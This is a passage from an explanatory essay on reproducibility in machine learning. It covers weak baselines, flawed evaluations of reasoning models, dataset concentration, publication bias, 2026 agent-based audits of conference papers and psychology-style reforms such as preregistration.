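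The researchers tuned the simple methods themselves but mostly used the published settings for the neural networks. This is fair when the data are the same, because the networks' inventors had every reason to choose good settings. A more serious limitation is the small sample of seven papers, which includes only those with usable code. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reported that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural networks. The two studies overlap, so the second is not independent confirmation.

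In metric learning, a network learns to place similar pictures close together. Papers had claimed great advances in this field over several years, but Kevin Musgrave and colleagues also found, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), that the improvements were marginal under equal conditions.

### A thousand times faster than a slow rival

Physicists and engineers use partial differential equations to describe how things like a fluid's speed and pressure change over space and time. Solving these equations on a computer can be slow, and many papers claim that a neural network does it much faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper that had compared a neural network's speed with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that the network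 was faster.

McGreivy and Hakim judged a comparison fair if it followed two rules. First, the methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because any standard method runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, even though McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

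They also reran the comparisons in ten papers with a better standard method, which beat the neural network in seven of them. The most cited paper had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times in the rerun. In the second most cited, a network that had seemed 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. These ten were mostly well-known papers on simple problems, so the proportion may not hold for the rest. But across the whole review, papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines produce the largest reported gains.

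Benchmarks are not really to blame for this. Researchers working on fluid equations had few agreed test problems and chose their own baselines. Recommender research had a similar problem. The papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined used more than 20 public datasets, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. McGreivy and Hakim want more shared challenges, with a standard baseline that authors cannot choose. That would help as long as somebody keeps the baseline strong.

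### Reasoning models that had started out better

Researchers still underestimate baselines for language models, even though the field has many shared benchmarks. In 2025, several widely discussed papers reported that reinforcement learning had made small language models much better at mathematics. In some of the results, models improved even when the training rewarded them at random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. In most of them, the score reported for the model before reinforcement learning was far below what its makers or other researchers had measured. In several, even the score after training was lower than the score other researchers had measured for the original model.

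A model can lose points for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as putting the answer where the grading program does not search for it. If training mainly teaches the model to write answers in the expected format, its score will rise, but a better prompt might have done the same without training.

A reader objected to one of the comparisons. The paper on random rewards had put the untrained model at 49%, while Chandak and colleagues put it at 64.3%, a figure they took from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The reader pointed out that the model's developers had reported only 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for a larger set of problems, and that two other papers had found about 64% on the set used in the comparison.

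The reader's stronger objection was that a better testing procedure might add 15 points to the scores both before and after training, in which case the gain would be real. Checking this would require testing both versions in the same way, but as far as Chandak and colleagues knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers "provide insufficient evidence". That seems right, because the analysis removes the reason to believe the gains but doesn't show that there were none.

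Software bugs can weaken a baseline without any bias on the researchers' part. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines papers that mix two kinds of training, learning from worked solutions and learning by trial and error. Many papers had reported that mixing them works better than the usual practice of doing one after the other, but the baselines for the usual practice were run on faulty software. To save memory, training programs process each batch of examples in several pieces. A bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training package, silently discarded some of the pieces, and a bug in another package, OpenRLHF, weighted the pieces incorrectly.

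With both bugs fixed, the usual practice beat all the mixed methods on mathematics benchmarks, even with a tenth of the normal number of trial-and-error steps. Sharing code had spread the mistake, because many of the papers had copied their setup from one earlier paper. Public code also made it possible for other people to find the mistake.

### Why does the method work?

An unfair comparison also weakens the explanation offered for a gain, since extra tuning may account for it. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis and colleagues tested this possibility on programs that predict the next word of a text. Researchers had been announcing a series of new designs, each with a better score. When Melis and colleagues tuned several designs with a large automated search, the standard LSTM, a kind of network that dates from 1997, outperformed the newer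 ones.

So the scores in the earlier papers could have been accurate while the explanation for them was wrong. Design can still matter. The Transformer, a design Google researchers introduced the same year, greatly improved how networks handle text, and nearly all large language models now use it.

For a small network, anyone with a few graphics cards can repeat an experiment like this. For the largest models, even their makers may be able to afford only one full training run. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine what researchers do instead. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) The ideal experiment would measure the effect of one change to a training recipe:

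effect = average result with the change − average result of the same recipe without it

For example, to learn whether adding mathematics texts to the training data improves reasoning, a company would have to train the full model with and without those texts, ideally several times each. Researchers who cannot do this have several substitutes, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Substitute | Example | What has to be true |
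|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Add the texts to a model one-ninetieth the size | The effect is the same, or changes predictably, in a large model |
| A cheaper change | Give the finished model some extra training on the texts | Late training works like early training |
| Models that already exist | Compare public models that had many such texts with models that had few | The models do not differ in other ways that matter |
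| One training run | Compare documents inside the training data with similar ones outside it | Training on one document does not affect the others |

Small models can be used to predict how well a large one will perform. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this accurately for a model with 67 billion parameters, using models that took a thousandth of the computation. But such predictions can fail when the training data or other settings change, and some abilities appear only in large models, so small ones provide no information about them. Researchers use small models to avoid the expense of training a large one, yet training a large one is the only way to be sure that a result carries over.

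Shortcuts that save computation can mislead privacy research. To test whether a model will reveal private documents from its training data, researchers often take a finished model and train it on some documents several times. Ordinary training usually uses each document once, and the model may retain little of it. These experiments therefore tend to exaggerate the danger, and a company that relies on them may weaken its model to prevent leaks that were already unlikely.

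In comparisons of existing models, the effects of design and training data are hard to separate. Newer models need much less computation than older ones to reach the same benchmark score. Designs have improved, but over the same years companies have also chosen training data that looks more and more like the benchmarks. Psychologists face the same problem when they use a survey instead of an experiment. Researchers usually adjust for the other factor statistically, but they cannot do so if companies do not publish what was in the data.

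Running an experiment within a single training run avoids differences between models. For example, researchers can measure how strongly a model memorises its training data by comparing its performance on documents it was trained on with its performance on similar documents left out of training. But all the training documents adjust the same network, so training on one may change how the model handles another. König and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to this problem.

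They argue that authors should say which of these assumptions they rely on, but do not estimate how often any of them fails in published work or how many existing explanations are wrong. The reports of improvement from random rewards show why stating the assumption matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage or Method?* that researchers reach different conclusions about such training depending on how well the model already suits the task. An explanation based on one well-prepared model may not apply to others.

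### What outsiders cannot check about closed models

Outsiders can use a closed commercial model but cannot inspect or retrain it. They can measure its score and try it on new tasks as easily as on old ones. The claim that a model works outside its benchmarks is therefore one of the easier ones to test.

Outside researchers cannot check why a company's closed model works. If the company announces that a new training method improved the model's reasoning, they cannot retrain the model without that method. They also cannot search the training data for test questions or count the versions the company tried and rejected. Models that anyone can download are only partly easier to check, because their makers often do not disclose the mix of training data, as König and colleagues note.

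Most companies use similar designs, so they have good commercial reasons to keep their data and training recipes secret. Publication does not force them to reveal much either. Koch and Peterson report that prominent laboratories such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their technical reports for peer review. Some projects, such as Marin, openly document their training recipes, and research on causes depends heavily on such projects.

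### A few datasets from a few institutions

Researchers have long complained that papers don't test whether a method works beyond its benchmark. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes a 1992 objection by Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, that researchers measured accuracy on a standard collection of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Collecting new data is expensive, and reviewers are less impressed by a good result on an unfamiliar dataset than by one on a famous benchmark.

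Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how much researchers rely on the same few datasets. They checked Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue, to see which datasets 26,691 papers had used for 133 tasks, such as recognising faces. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A task with five datasets and 100 papers would have that coefficient if 68 papers used one dataset and 8 used each of the others.

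After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there depended on the statistical model. Datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of all uses.

Researchers also borrow datasets made for other tasks. In half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of the datasets that papers used were borrowed. Image generation was the extreme case, with only about 7% of papers using a dataset made for that task. Borrowing is often harmless, and some concentration on the same datasets is useful, because teams need a shared benchmark to compare results. But a fault in a popular dataset affects many papers. Several of the leading face-recognition datasets contained too few women and people with dark skin, while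 police forces were already using the technology.

The catalogue relies on volunteers and has gaps. The figures end before chatbots became popular and cannot show that concentration made any particular result wrong.

Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks also narrowed the range of methods researchers used. They call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", comparing it to a farm that grows a single, very productive crop. Until about 2012, several families of methods competed. Some were easy to interpret, and others learned from little data. Papers often included a graph of how accuracy grew with the number of training examples, so a method that learned quickly could look good even if it did not finish first. A table of final scores does not show that advantage. From 2013, publications on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, grew very quickly, while work on the older families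 stayed about level.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to benchmarks. Graphics cards and large datasets favoured neural networks, and so did the companies that owned most of both. Neural networks also did better on tasks that people cared about. Koch and Peterson accept that these forces worked together, and they don't think anyone can answer whether a monoculture is better or worse for knowledge overall. Their strongest argument is the narrower one that if publication depends on accuracy, few people will find out how good the alternatives are at anything else.

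### Psychology's file drawer and the missing comparison

Negative results are the least likely to be published. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled papers that apply machine learning to differential equations and looked at the 232 whose abstracts reported how an experiment had turned out. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

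This could simply mean that the methods work. To test that, McGreivy and Hakim looked at papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists agree are much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. If authors reported speed regardless of the result, these papers would mention it about as often as papers on the supposedly fast methods. But 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods mentioned speed in the abstract, compared with 5 of the 60 papers on the slow networks. Only 7 of the 60 compared speeds anywhere in the paper.

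Some of those authors may have thought it pointless to repeat what their colleagues already knew. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of biased reporting rather than proof. But a newcomer who read all 136 papers would greatly overestimate how fast neural networks are.

Nelson and colleagues doubt that psychologists ever left many whole studies unpublished. The papers on slow networks fit that view, because they were published but omitted the unfavourable comparison, much as psychologists omitted some outcome measures from their reports.

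A study that fails entirely probably matters less in machine learning than in psychology. When a psychologist fails to find an effect that others have reported, the result counts against a published claim. Most failed training runs count only against a new, unpublished idea, and few people would want to read about all of them. The exceptions are failures of methods that other people already use or are likely to try. If nobody reports these, each laboratory has to discover them for itself.

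Authors have little reason to report negative results, because publishing a careful failure weakens the case for the next grant. McGreivy and Hakim think that most researchers in their field mean well but are more interested in where machine learning helps than in where it doesn't. They also point out that academic and industry jobs in the field depend on the assumption that machine learning will be useful to science.

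## How often do published results hold up when others run them?

Few researchers gain anything from rerunning other people's experiments, so for years nobody knew how many machine-learning results would hold up. AI agents have made rerunning them much easier, and by 2026 four groups had used agents to check recent conference papers. Their headline success rates range from 8% to 51%. Projects in psychology and the social sciences published rates between 28% and 58% the same year. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each project counted as a success, and some comes from agents that stopped before finishing.

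### Psychology and the social sciences in 2026

The 164 social-science replications mentioned earlier were part of SCORE, a project backed by DARPA. Tim Errington, one of its leaders, told Science Friday that earlier projects had raised doubts about how much confidence published research deserves. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who took no part in SCORE, told Zimmer (2026) that she could think of nothing on the same scale.

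About half of the claims that SCORE tested with new data showed the same pattern again. When researchers in another part of the work reanalysed the original data, only about a third of their results closely matched the published ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports both figures, crediting the first to Tyner and colleagues and the second to Aczel and colleagues. The second figure is perhaps more troubling. A reanalysis involves no new participants, so an unlucky sample cannot explain a mismatch. Either somebody made a mistake or the analysts made different choices that changed the answer.

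Rerunning the original analysis on the original data should be easier. The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, tried this with a leading journal and published *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* in September 2026. The rate of full reproducibility was 58.2% from the final data, which are the cleaned figures used in the analysis, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Anyone who starts from the raw data must also repeat the cleaning, including decisions about which participants to exclude.

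According to the same guidelines, Brodeur and colleagues also found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code. Fields without a sharing rule may well have more of these errors, because nobody can look for them unless authors share their code.

### Machine learning before the agents

In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and had succeeded with about 63% of them. Because he wrote new code, this was replication, a harder test than running existing code. An earlier team, Collberg and Proebsting, checked only whether shared code would run, and it did for 48.3% of 601 computer-science papers. Coakley and colleagues, who cite both efforts, point out that manual checks cover few papers and that the checkers' choice of papers can bias the result.

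Their own study of 56,800 papers avoids that problem by not rerunning anything. A language model recorded what each paper shared, and the researchers then applied success rates from an earlier experiment by Gundersen and colleagues:

estimated rate = 0.86 × share with open code and data + 0.33 × share with open data only

In 2014, 11% of the papers that reported experiments shared both code and data, and another 57% used open data without sharing code, so the formula gives 28%. In 2024, the shares were 64% and 27%, so the formula gives 64%. Papers with private data add nothing to either total.

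The two success rates come from only 22 papers. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of the seven that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. The 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 97% for the first rate and 15% to 58% for the second. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% if both true rates were at the bottom of their intervals, and 78% if both were at the top.

The rise over time is also less informative than it looks, because the formula uses the same two rates for every year. The estimate therefore goes up whenever more authors share their code, even if the code gets worse. Coakley and colleagues did measure the sharing itself, which increased nearly sixfold.

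### What the shared code contains

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues tested whether the code shared with papers could have produced the published results. They built an AI agent called AuditOwl and gave it 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers that reported experiments, 87 of which had code it could retrieve. AuditOwl searched the code for the part that produced each result. It found code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers.

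It also listed 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Mostly, parts of the code were missing or did something different from what the paper described. Language models can invent problems, so AuditOwl tried to refute each finding in a second pass before reporting it. Eleven machine-learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings and judged two to be wrong and another ten to be trivial.

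That is a low rate of false alarms, but the check could not show how many problems AuditOwl had missed. Missing code also doesn't mean that a result is false, since an author may have made a table with a short script and never uploaded it. The 8% is best read as the share of papers in which an outsider can trace every step from code to result.

A study from late 2025 used a program based on GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective errors, such as a wrong equation or a gap in a proof, according to the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026) in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*. The program did not assess novelty or importance. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the flagged errors concerned mathematics and formulas. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

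The 99.2% figure sounds worse than it is. Only about 83% of the program's findings were correct, which leaves roughly 0.8 false alarms per paper. If these fell at random, a paper with no errors would still have a better than even chance of getting at least one. But the program also missed about four in ten of the real errors. A wrong sign in a printed formula may have no effect on the experiments, so it is more useful to know that 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 23.8% of the ICLR papers had at least one flagged error serious enough to affect how readers should interpret the results.

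Programs that look for errors have improved quickly since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on economics papers that evaluate government policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and the best model of July 2026 found 99% in papers with a single error. A repeat of the GPT-5 study would probably find more errors in the same papers, so counts from different programs cannot show whether papers are getting better or worse.

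### Three definitions of a successful rerun

SAI, a company that reviews research with AI, ran the code as well as reading it. In July 2026 it published an audit of all 168 papers that ICML, another of the field's main conferences, had selected for talks that year from 23,918 submissions. Its agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each of the paper's claims. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), only 104 of the papers had public code, and SAI completed 105 reruns. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. For the median paper, they reproduced 28–30% of the claims.

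Press accounts disagree about the total from which the 34 and the eight are drawn. 机器之心 gives 105, the number of completed reruns, while 程 gives 92, the number of papers with at least five checkable claims. SAI calculated its scores separately for papers with at least one, three or five checkable claims, so the 92 are most likely the papers among the 105 that had at least five. That makes 92 the better denominator, and the rate for the eight papers is 8.7%. Using 105 would lower it only slightly, to 7.6%. Dividing by all 168 would give 5%, but would count papers that SAI never managed to run as failures.

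Some mismatches were glaring. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its authors released a model with 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. Another paper reported reliability scores from a model that acted as judge, but its public code contained neither the judge nor any program that could have calculated the scores.

The largest audit was a public contest, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Anyone could choose a paper from the conference, have a coding agent try to reproduce its results, and publish a logbook of what it found between 15 July and 2 August. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, organised the contest with alphaXiv, which makes software for reproducing papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The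 logbooks cover about 35% of the 6,352 papers that ICML accepted, a total given in 陈's *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (2026).

An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that somebody had falsified or contested. These categories can overlap, because a paper usually has several claims and participants made about three attempts per paper. The 51% figure is generous, because one verified claim in any of those attempts was enough for a paper to count. Participants also chose their papers, and probably avoided many that looked impossible to reproduce.

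*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter and simpler rule. For each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, an agent had to obtain one specified number, within a stated tolerance, from an experiment it had run itself. For a paper on adapting models that link pictures and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard collection of satellite images. The researchers chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. Each of four agents tried every paper once.

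| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

The last row is replication because the agent had to write the program itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups, and Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third. Overall, 18% of the 400 attempts succeeded.

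Salunkhe and colleagues deliberately made the three groups about equal in size, so their average does not describe the conference. In their larger sample of papers, the three kinds of release made up 33%, 44% and 13%. With those weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own would reproduce about 30% of such papers. The same sample suggests that about 86% of these papers come with code, close to AuditOwl's 87%.

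### Why did the run fail?

When an agent fails to reproduce a published result, the claim may be false, but the agent may also have made a mistake, a file may have been missing, or the computing budget may have been too small.

The clearest evidence of agents' mistakes comes from Salunkhe and colleagues. They had opened every link by hand, so they knew that the code, data and model were available for the first group of papers. They also gave the agents what they estimated was enough computing time, and failed attempts used only 29% of it on average. On the papers given the most time, the agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. The most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. A person with weeks to spare would surely have reproduced more of these results.

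None of the four agents ran on the strongest models available by late 2026, and the model only partly explains how often an agent succeeds. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses of social-science papers. GPT-5.4 succeeded more often in one piece of agent software than in two others because it read and wrote much more text there before finishing, which also cost more. The papers and the model were the same, so the difference in success rates did not come from the quality of the research.

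Agents do well on some replication tasks. They get nearly full marks on CORE-Bench, an older test in which they rerun working code from papers already known to be reproducible. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) are optimistic about replication by agents in that field, where the typical claim is a precise number, such as an error below 5%. Rebuilding a whole paper is harder. *PaperBench* (2025) had agents do this for 20 ICML papers and split the work into 8,316 small tasks so that they could earn partial credit. In *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？*, 允中 (October 2026) reported a replication rate as low as 13.98% on a newer test, PaperBenchX, although OpenAI's models were by then solving famous mathematical problems.

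Missing material accounted for many of SAI's failures. Some code would not run or depended on software that no longer worked, and some instructions were incomplete. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can reproduce their results exactly. People who try to run published code often complain about the same problems on GitHub, where most researchers post their code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used such complaints to test agents on 1,149 papers.

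SAI's budget also had a large effect on the scores. The median rose from 28–30% to 42–50% when SAI left out experiments that it had not started, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, so a large part of the apparent failure was unfinished work.

| Audit | Agent's mistake | Missing file | Small budget | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditOwl | Second pass, and people check a sample | Reported as a finding | Does not arise, as it repeats no experiments | Detected only if the code contradicts the paper |
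| SAI | Not separated in the published rates | Listed as a cause | Scores recalculated without unfinished runs | Mixed with agents' mistakes |
| Hugging Face | Several teams can try the same paper | Often left as inconclusive | Labelled "toy" scale | Organisers recheck every claimed falsification |
| RECLAIM | Errors classified from the logs | Excluded by hand beforehand | Generous grant, mostly unused | Mixed with agents' mistakes |

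Only the Hugging Face contest produced more than a few confirmed cases of false claims. Participants found, for example, a flawed theorem about robustness, a program that minimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by the filler used to make texts equal in length. When the organisers wrote to the authors, several accepted the findings and began making corrections. An author's agreement is much better evidence of an error than a failed run. But some of the claimed falsifications were wrong, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

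A success is easier to interpret than a failure, provided the agent did not copy the expected number from the paper. To catch copying, Salunkhe and colleagues had another language model trace each result back to the run that produced it, and they gave copied numbers a score of zero. Three people graded almost all the runs without seeing that model's scores. The model agreed with them fairly well on which runs counted as reproduced, with an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. A confirmed success therefore shows that the number can be reproduced. Because a failure leaves that question open, the rates in the RECLAIM table are closer to minimum values than to estimates of how many papers are sound.

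### Points, prizes and products

The Hugging Face contest rewarded participants for reaching a verdict. A full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points per claim, a small-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else, including an honest "could not tell", earned none (Hugging Face, 2026). Scoring reproduction and falsification equally removed the usual preference for positive results, but a claim that took seconds to check earned as many points as one that took days.

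Some participants judged claims without repeating the paper's experiments. In *Falsification logbook*, procreations declared all six claims of a paper on reasoning in language models false after a few seconds of arithmetic, without running any model. The paper reported a fall of 45%, for instance, but procreations calculated 35% from its tables. If the arithmetic is right, the authors should correct their figures, but it doesn't show whether the experiments would give the same results again. In *Reproducibility logbook*, procreations marked a claim about how a collection of sounds had been built as verified because the paper's text was consistent with itself. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, jighomena offered a test on ten problems as a substitute for testing a paper's claims in full and expected two points for it. These verdicts were the participants' own, and the automated judge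 had instructions not to rely on them.

The contest also let participants replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still count the result as a full reproduction. This saved money but did not test the original claim directly, which may still be true of the commercial model even if the open one behaves differently.

All the auditors had interests of their own. Hugging Face paid the main prizes in credit for its own computing service, and there was a separate prize for people who used alphaXiv's software. The organisers had already written in their guide for agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, that many papers come without code or make their claims hard to reproduce. SAI sells reviews, so a finding that the best papers at a top conference mostly fail a rerun is good publicity for it. Its co-founder, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, had argued a few months before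 the audit that peer review cannot continue without AI. *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* (Tan, 2026) presents a tool for AI-assisted review.

The academics are not neutral either. Salunkhe and colleagues were introducing a benchmark, and a benchmark that agents already pass is of little use. Iversen and colleagues wanted to show that their auditor finds real problems. In the social sciences, Errington's employer, the Center for Open Science, promotes data sharing and preregistration, and the Institute for Replication exists to recheck published work. This doesn't make any of the figures wrong, but hardly any of these groups would have been disappointed by a low rate. Results that outsiders can check, such as RECLAIM's, whose run logs are published, therefore deserve more weight.

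### What a rerun costs

SAI estimated the cost of repeating every experiment in each of 105 papers at Google's public prices for rented computers. The median was about $8,900, but 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Few reviewers could afford even the median cost, and university groups could not afford to check the most expensive papers.

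Checking a single number is far cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues allowed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, or $192 at the rate they assumed. They stayed within this limit by choosing each paper's smallest adequate experiment and leaving out papers that needed more, so the two sums cover different work. A small experiment may also provide little evidence about whether a method works at large scale. Still, a conference could afford to rerun one number from every paper it selects for a talk, and could ask the authors to name that number when they submit.

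Reading a paper with AI costs even less. Tan promises a good review for the price of a coffee, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest cost of detecting half of the errors in a paper fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. If prices keep falling at this rate, automated readers will soon check nearly every paper for wrong sums and missing files. This may be enough for theorems, since *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* says the test of a theorem is whether it follows from its assumptions, but experiments still have to be run on a computer.

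Even a complete rerun will not reveal that a baseline was poorly tuned or that the authors fixed a lucky random seed in their code. The 2026 audits covered many more papers than rival researchers ever would, but they did not systematically retune the baselines or repeat the training with new seeds.

### Which comparisons between the fields are fair?

| Source | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
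| SCORE, new data | A claim shows the same pattern | About 50% |
| SCORE, same data | A reanalysis closely matches the original | About 33% |
| Institute for Replication | Full reproduction from final data | 58.2% |
| Institute for Replication | Full reproduction from raw data | 28.4% |
| Raff | A paper works when written afresh | 63% |
| Coakley and colleagues | None, as the rate is an estimate from shared code and data | 64% |
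| Iversen and colleagues | Code exists for every traced result | 8% |
| SAI | More than 80% of a paper's claims reproduced | 8.7% |
| Abid | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| Abid | The whole paper reproduced | 12% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | One chosen number obtained, by the best agent | 15–41% |

The threshold a project sets for success can by itself produce a large gap in reported rates, so SAI's 8.7% and SCORE's 50% do not show that machine learning is in far worse shape than psychology. Suppose every claim in a field has a 70% chance of holding up, independently of the others. A project that tests one claim per paper will report a success rate of about 70%. A project that tests five claims per paper and requires more than 80% of them to hold up needs all five to succeed, so it will report about 17%.

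SCORE's replications also have no close counterpart among the machine-learning figures, because they used new data and nearly all the machine-learning checks, including the reimplementations, kept the original datasets. Raff's 63% is therefore not evidence that machine-learning claims replicate more often than psychological ones. The rebuilt ImageNet test set did contain new data, but it was used only to test well-known models.

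Reproduction allows a fairer comparison, because in both fields it tests whether the authors' own materials produce the published number. Final data in psychology correspond roughly to a trained model in machine learning, since either leaves the checker only the last step to carry out. Raw data correspond to code and data without the trained model. The success rate drops in both fields when the checker has to start from an earlier stage, from 58.2% to 28.4% in psychology and from 41% to 27% in machine learning. That pattern is probably real, although the two machine-learning groups contain different papers. The gap between the fields (58.2% versus 41%) means much less, because a stronger agent would raise the machine-learning figure.

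Using the same checker for both fields would remove this problem, and Kohler and colleagues have done the social-science half. Their three best agents rebuilt results that pointed in the same direction as the originals more than 85% of the time and fell within the 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. These rates are much higher than RECLAIM's, but the analyses need little computing, and confidence intervals in social science can be wide. To compare the fields, someone would have to give the same agents, with the same budget, a random sample of papers from each. They would also have to base the tolerance for a machine-learning score on how much it varies between seeds and test items, so that a near miss counted the same way in both fields.

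## Do psychology's reforms work, and do they suit machine learning?

An agent that reruns a paper's code can check whether the reported number can be reproduced, but not how many other numbers the authors saw before it. Psychologists ran into the same limit after 2011, so most of their reforms target what researchers do before a paper is published. Machine-learning researchers have tried nearly all of these reforms, some for almost a decade.

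### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration targets researcher degrees of freedom. Before collecting data, researchers post their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis on a website that records the date. They may still change the plan, but they have to say so, and readers can compare the new plan with the original. If the Beatles study had been preregistered with no mention of fathers' ages, readers could have seen that the adjustment that produced p = 0.040 was unplanned.

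For a registered report, the journal sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. This also targets publication bias, because the journal can't reject the study for a null result.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology, the field of Bem's experiments. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of the new *European Journal of Parapsychology*, introduced a rule that experimenters should state their hypotheses and outline their experiments before starting. Psychologists in general adopted preregistration only after the replication crisis, and one popular website now holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

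The evidence is best for registered reports. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology articles with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. If half of psychologists' hypotheses were true, and their studies had 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, honest reporting would give a positive result about 48% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05). Even if every hypothesis were true, the rate would be only 90%, so it is hard to see how the ordinary articles could have reached 96% without some selection. But the comparison was observational. Authors choose the format themselves, and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which people often do because they doubt the original.

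Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, by Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. However, when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration, they found neither smaller effects nor fewer positive results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples. A plan can be too vague to restrict researchers, and researchers also depart from their plans. In an early check of 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*, only two had followed their plans completely. A journal can still reject a preregistered study that found no effect. The promise to publish may therefore matter at least as much as the plan.

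### Why machine learning has mostly not preregistered

ICCV, a computer-vision conference, hosted a workshop on preregistration in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted others in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged proposals before the authors had run the experiments. The workshops produced some papers, but by 2023 Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the workshops had changed how other researchers worked.

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle text. They found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of them led by members of their own team. They proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, such as what they expect to happen, which settings they will use and how they will split the data. The list also asks what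 kinds of mistakes they expect a program to make and how they will pick examples of its output, since papers tend to print flattering ones. The team most favored registered reports, partly because reviewers could catch a flaw before anyone had paid for the computing.

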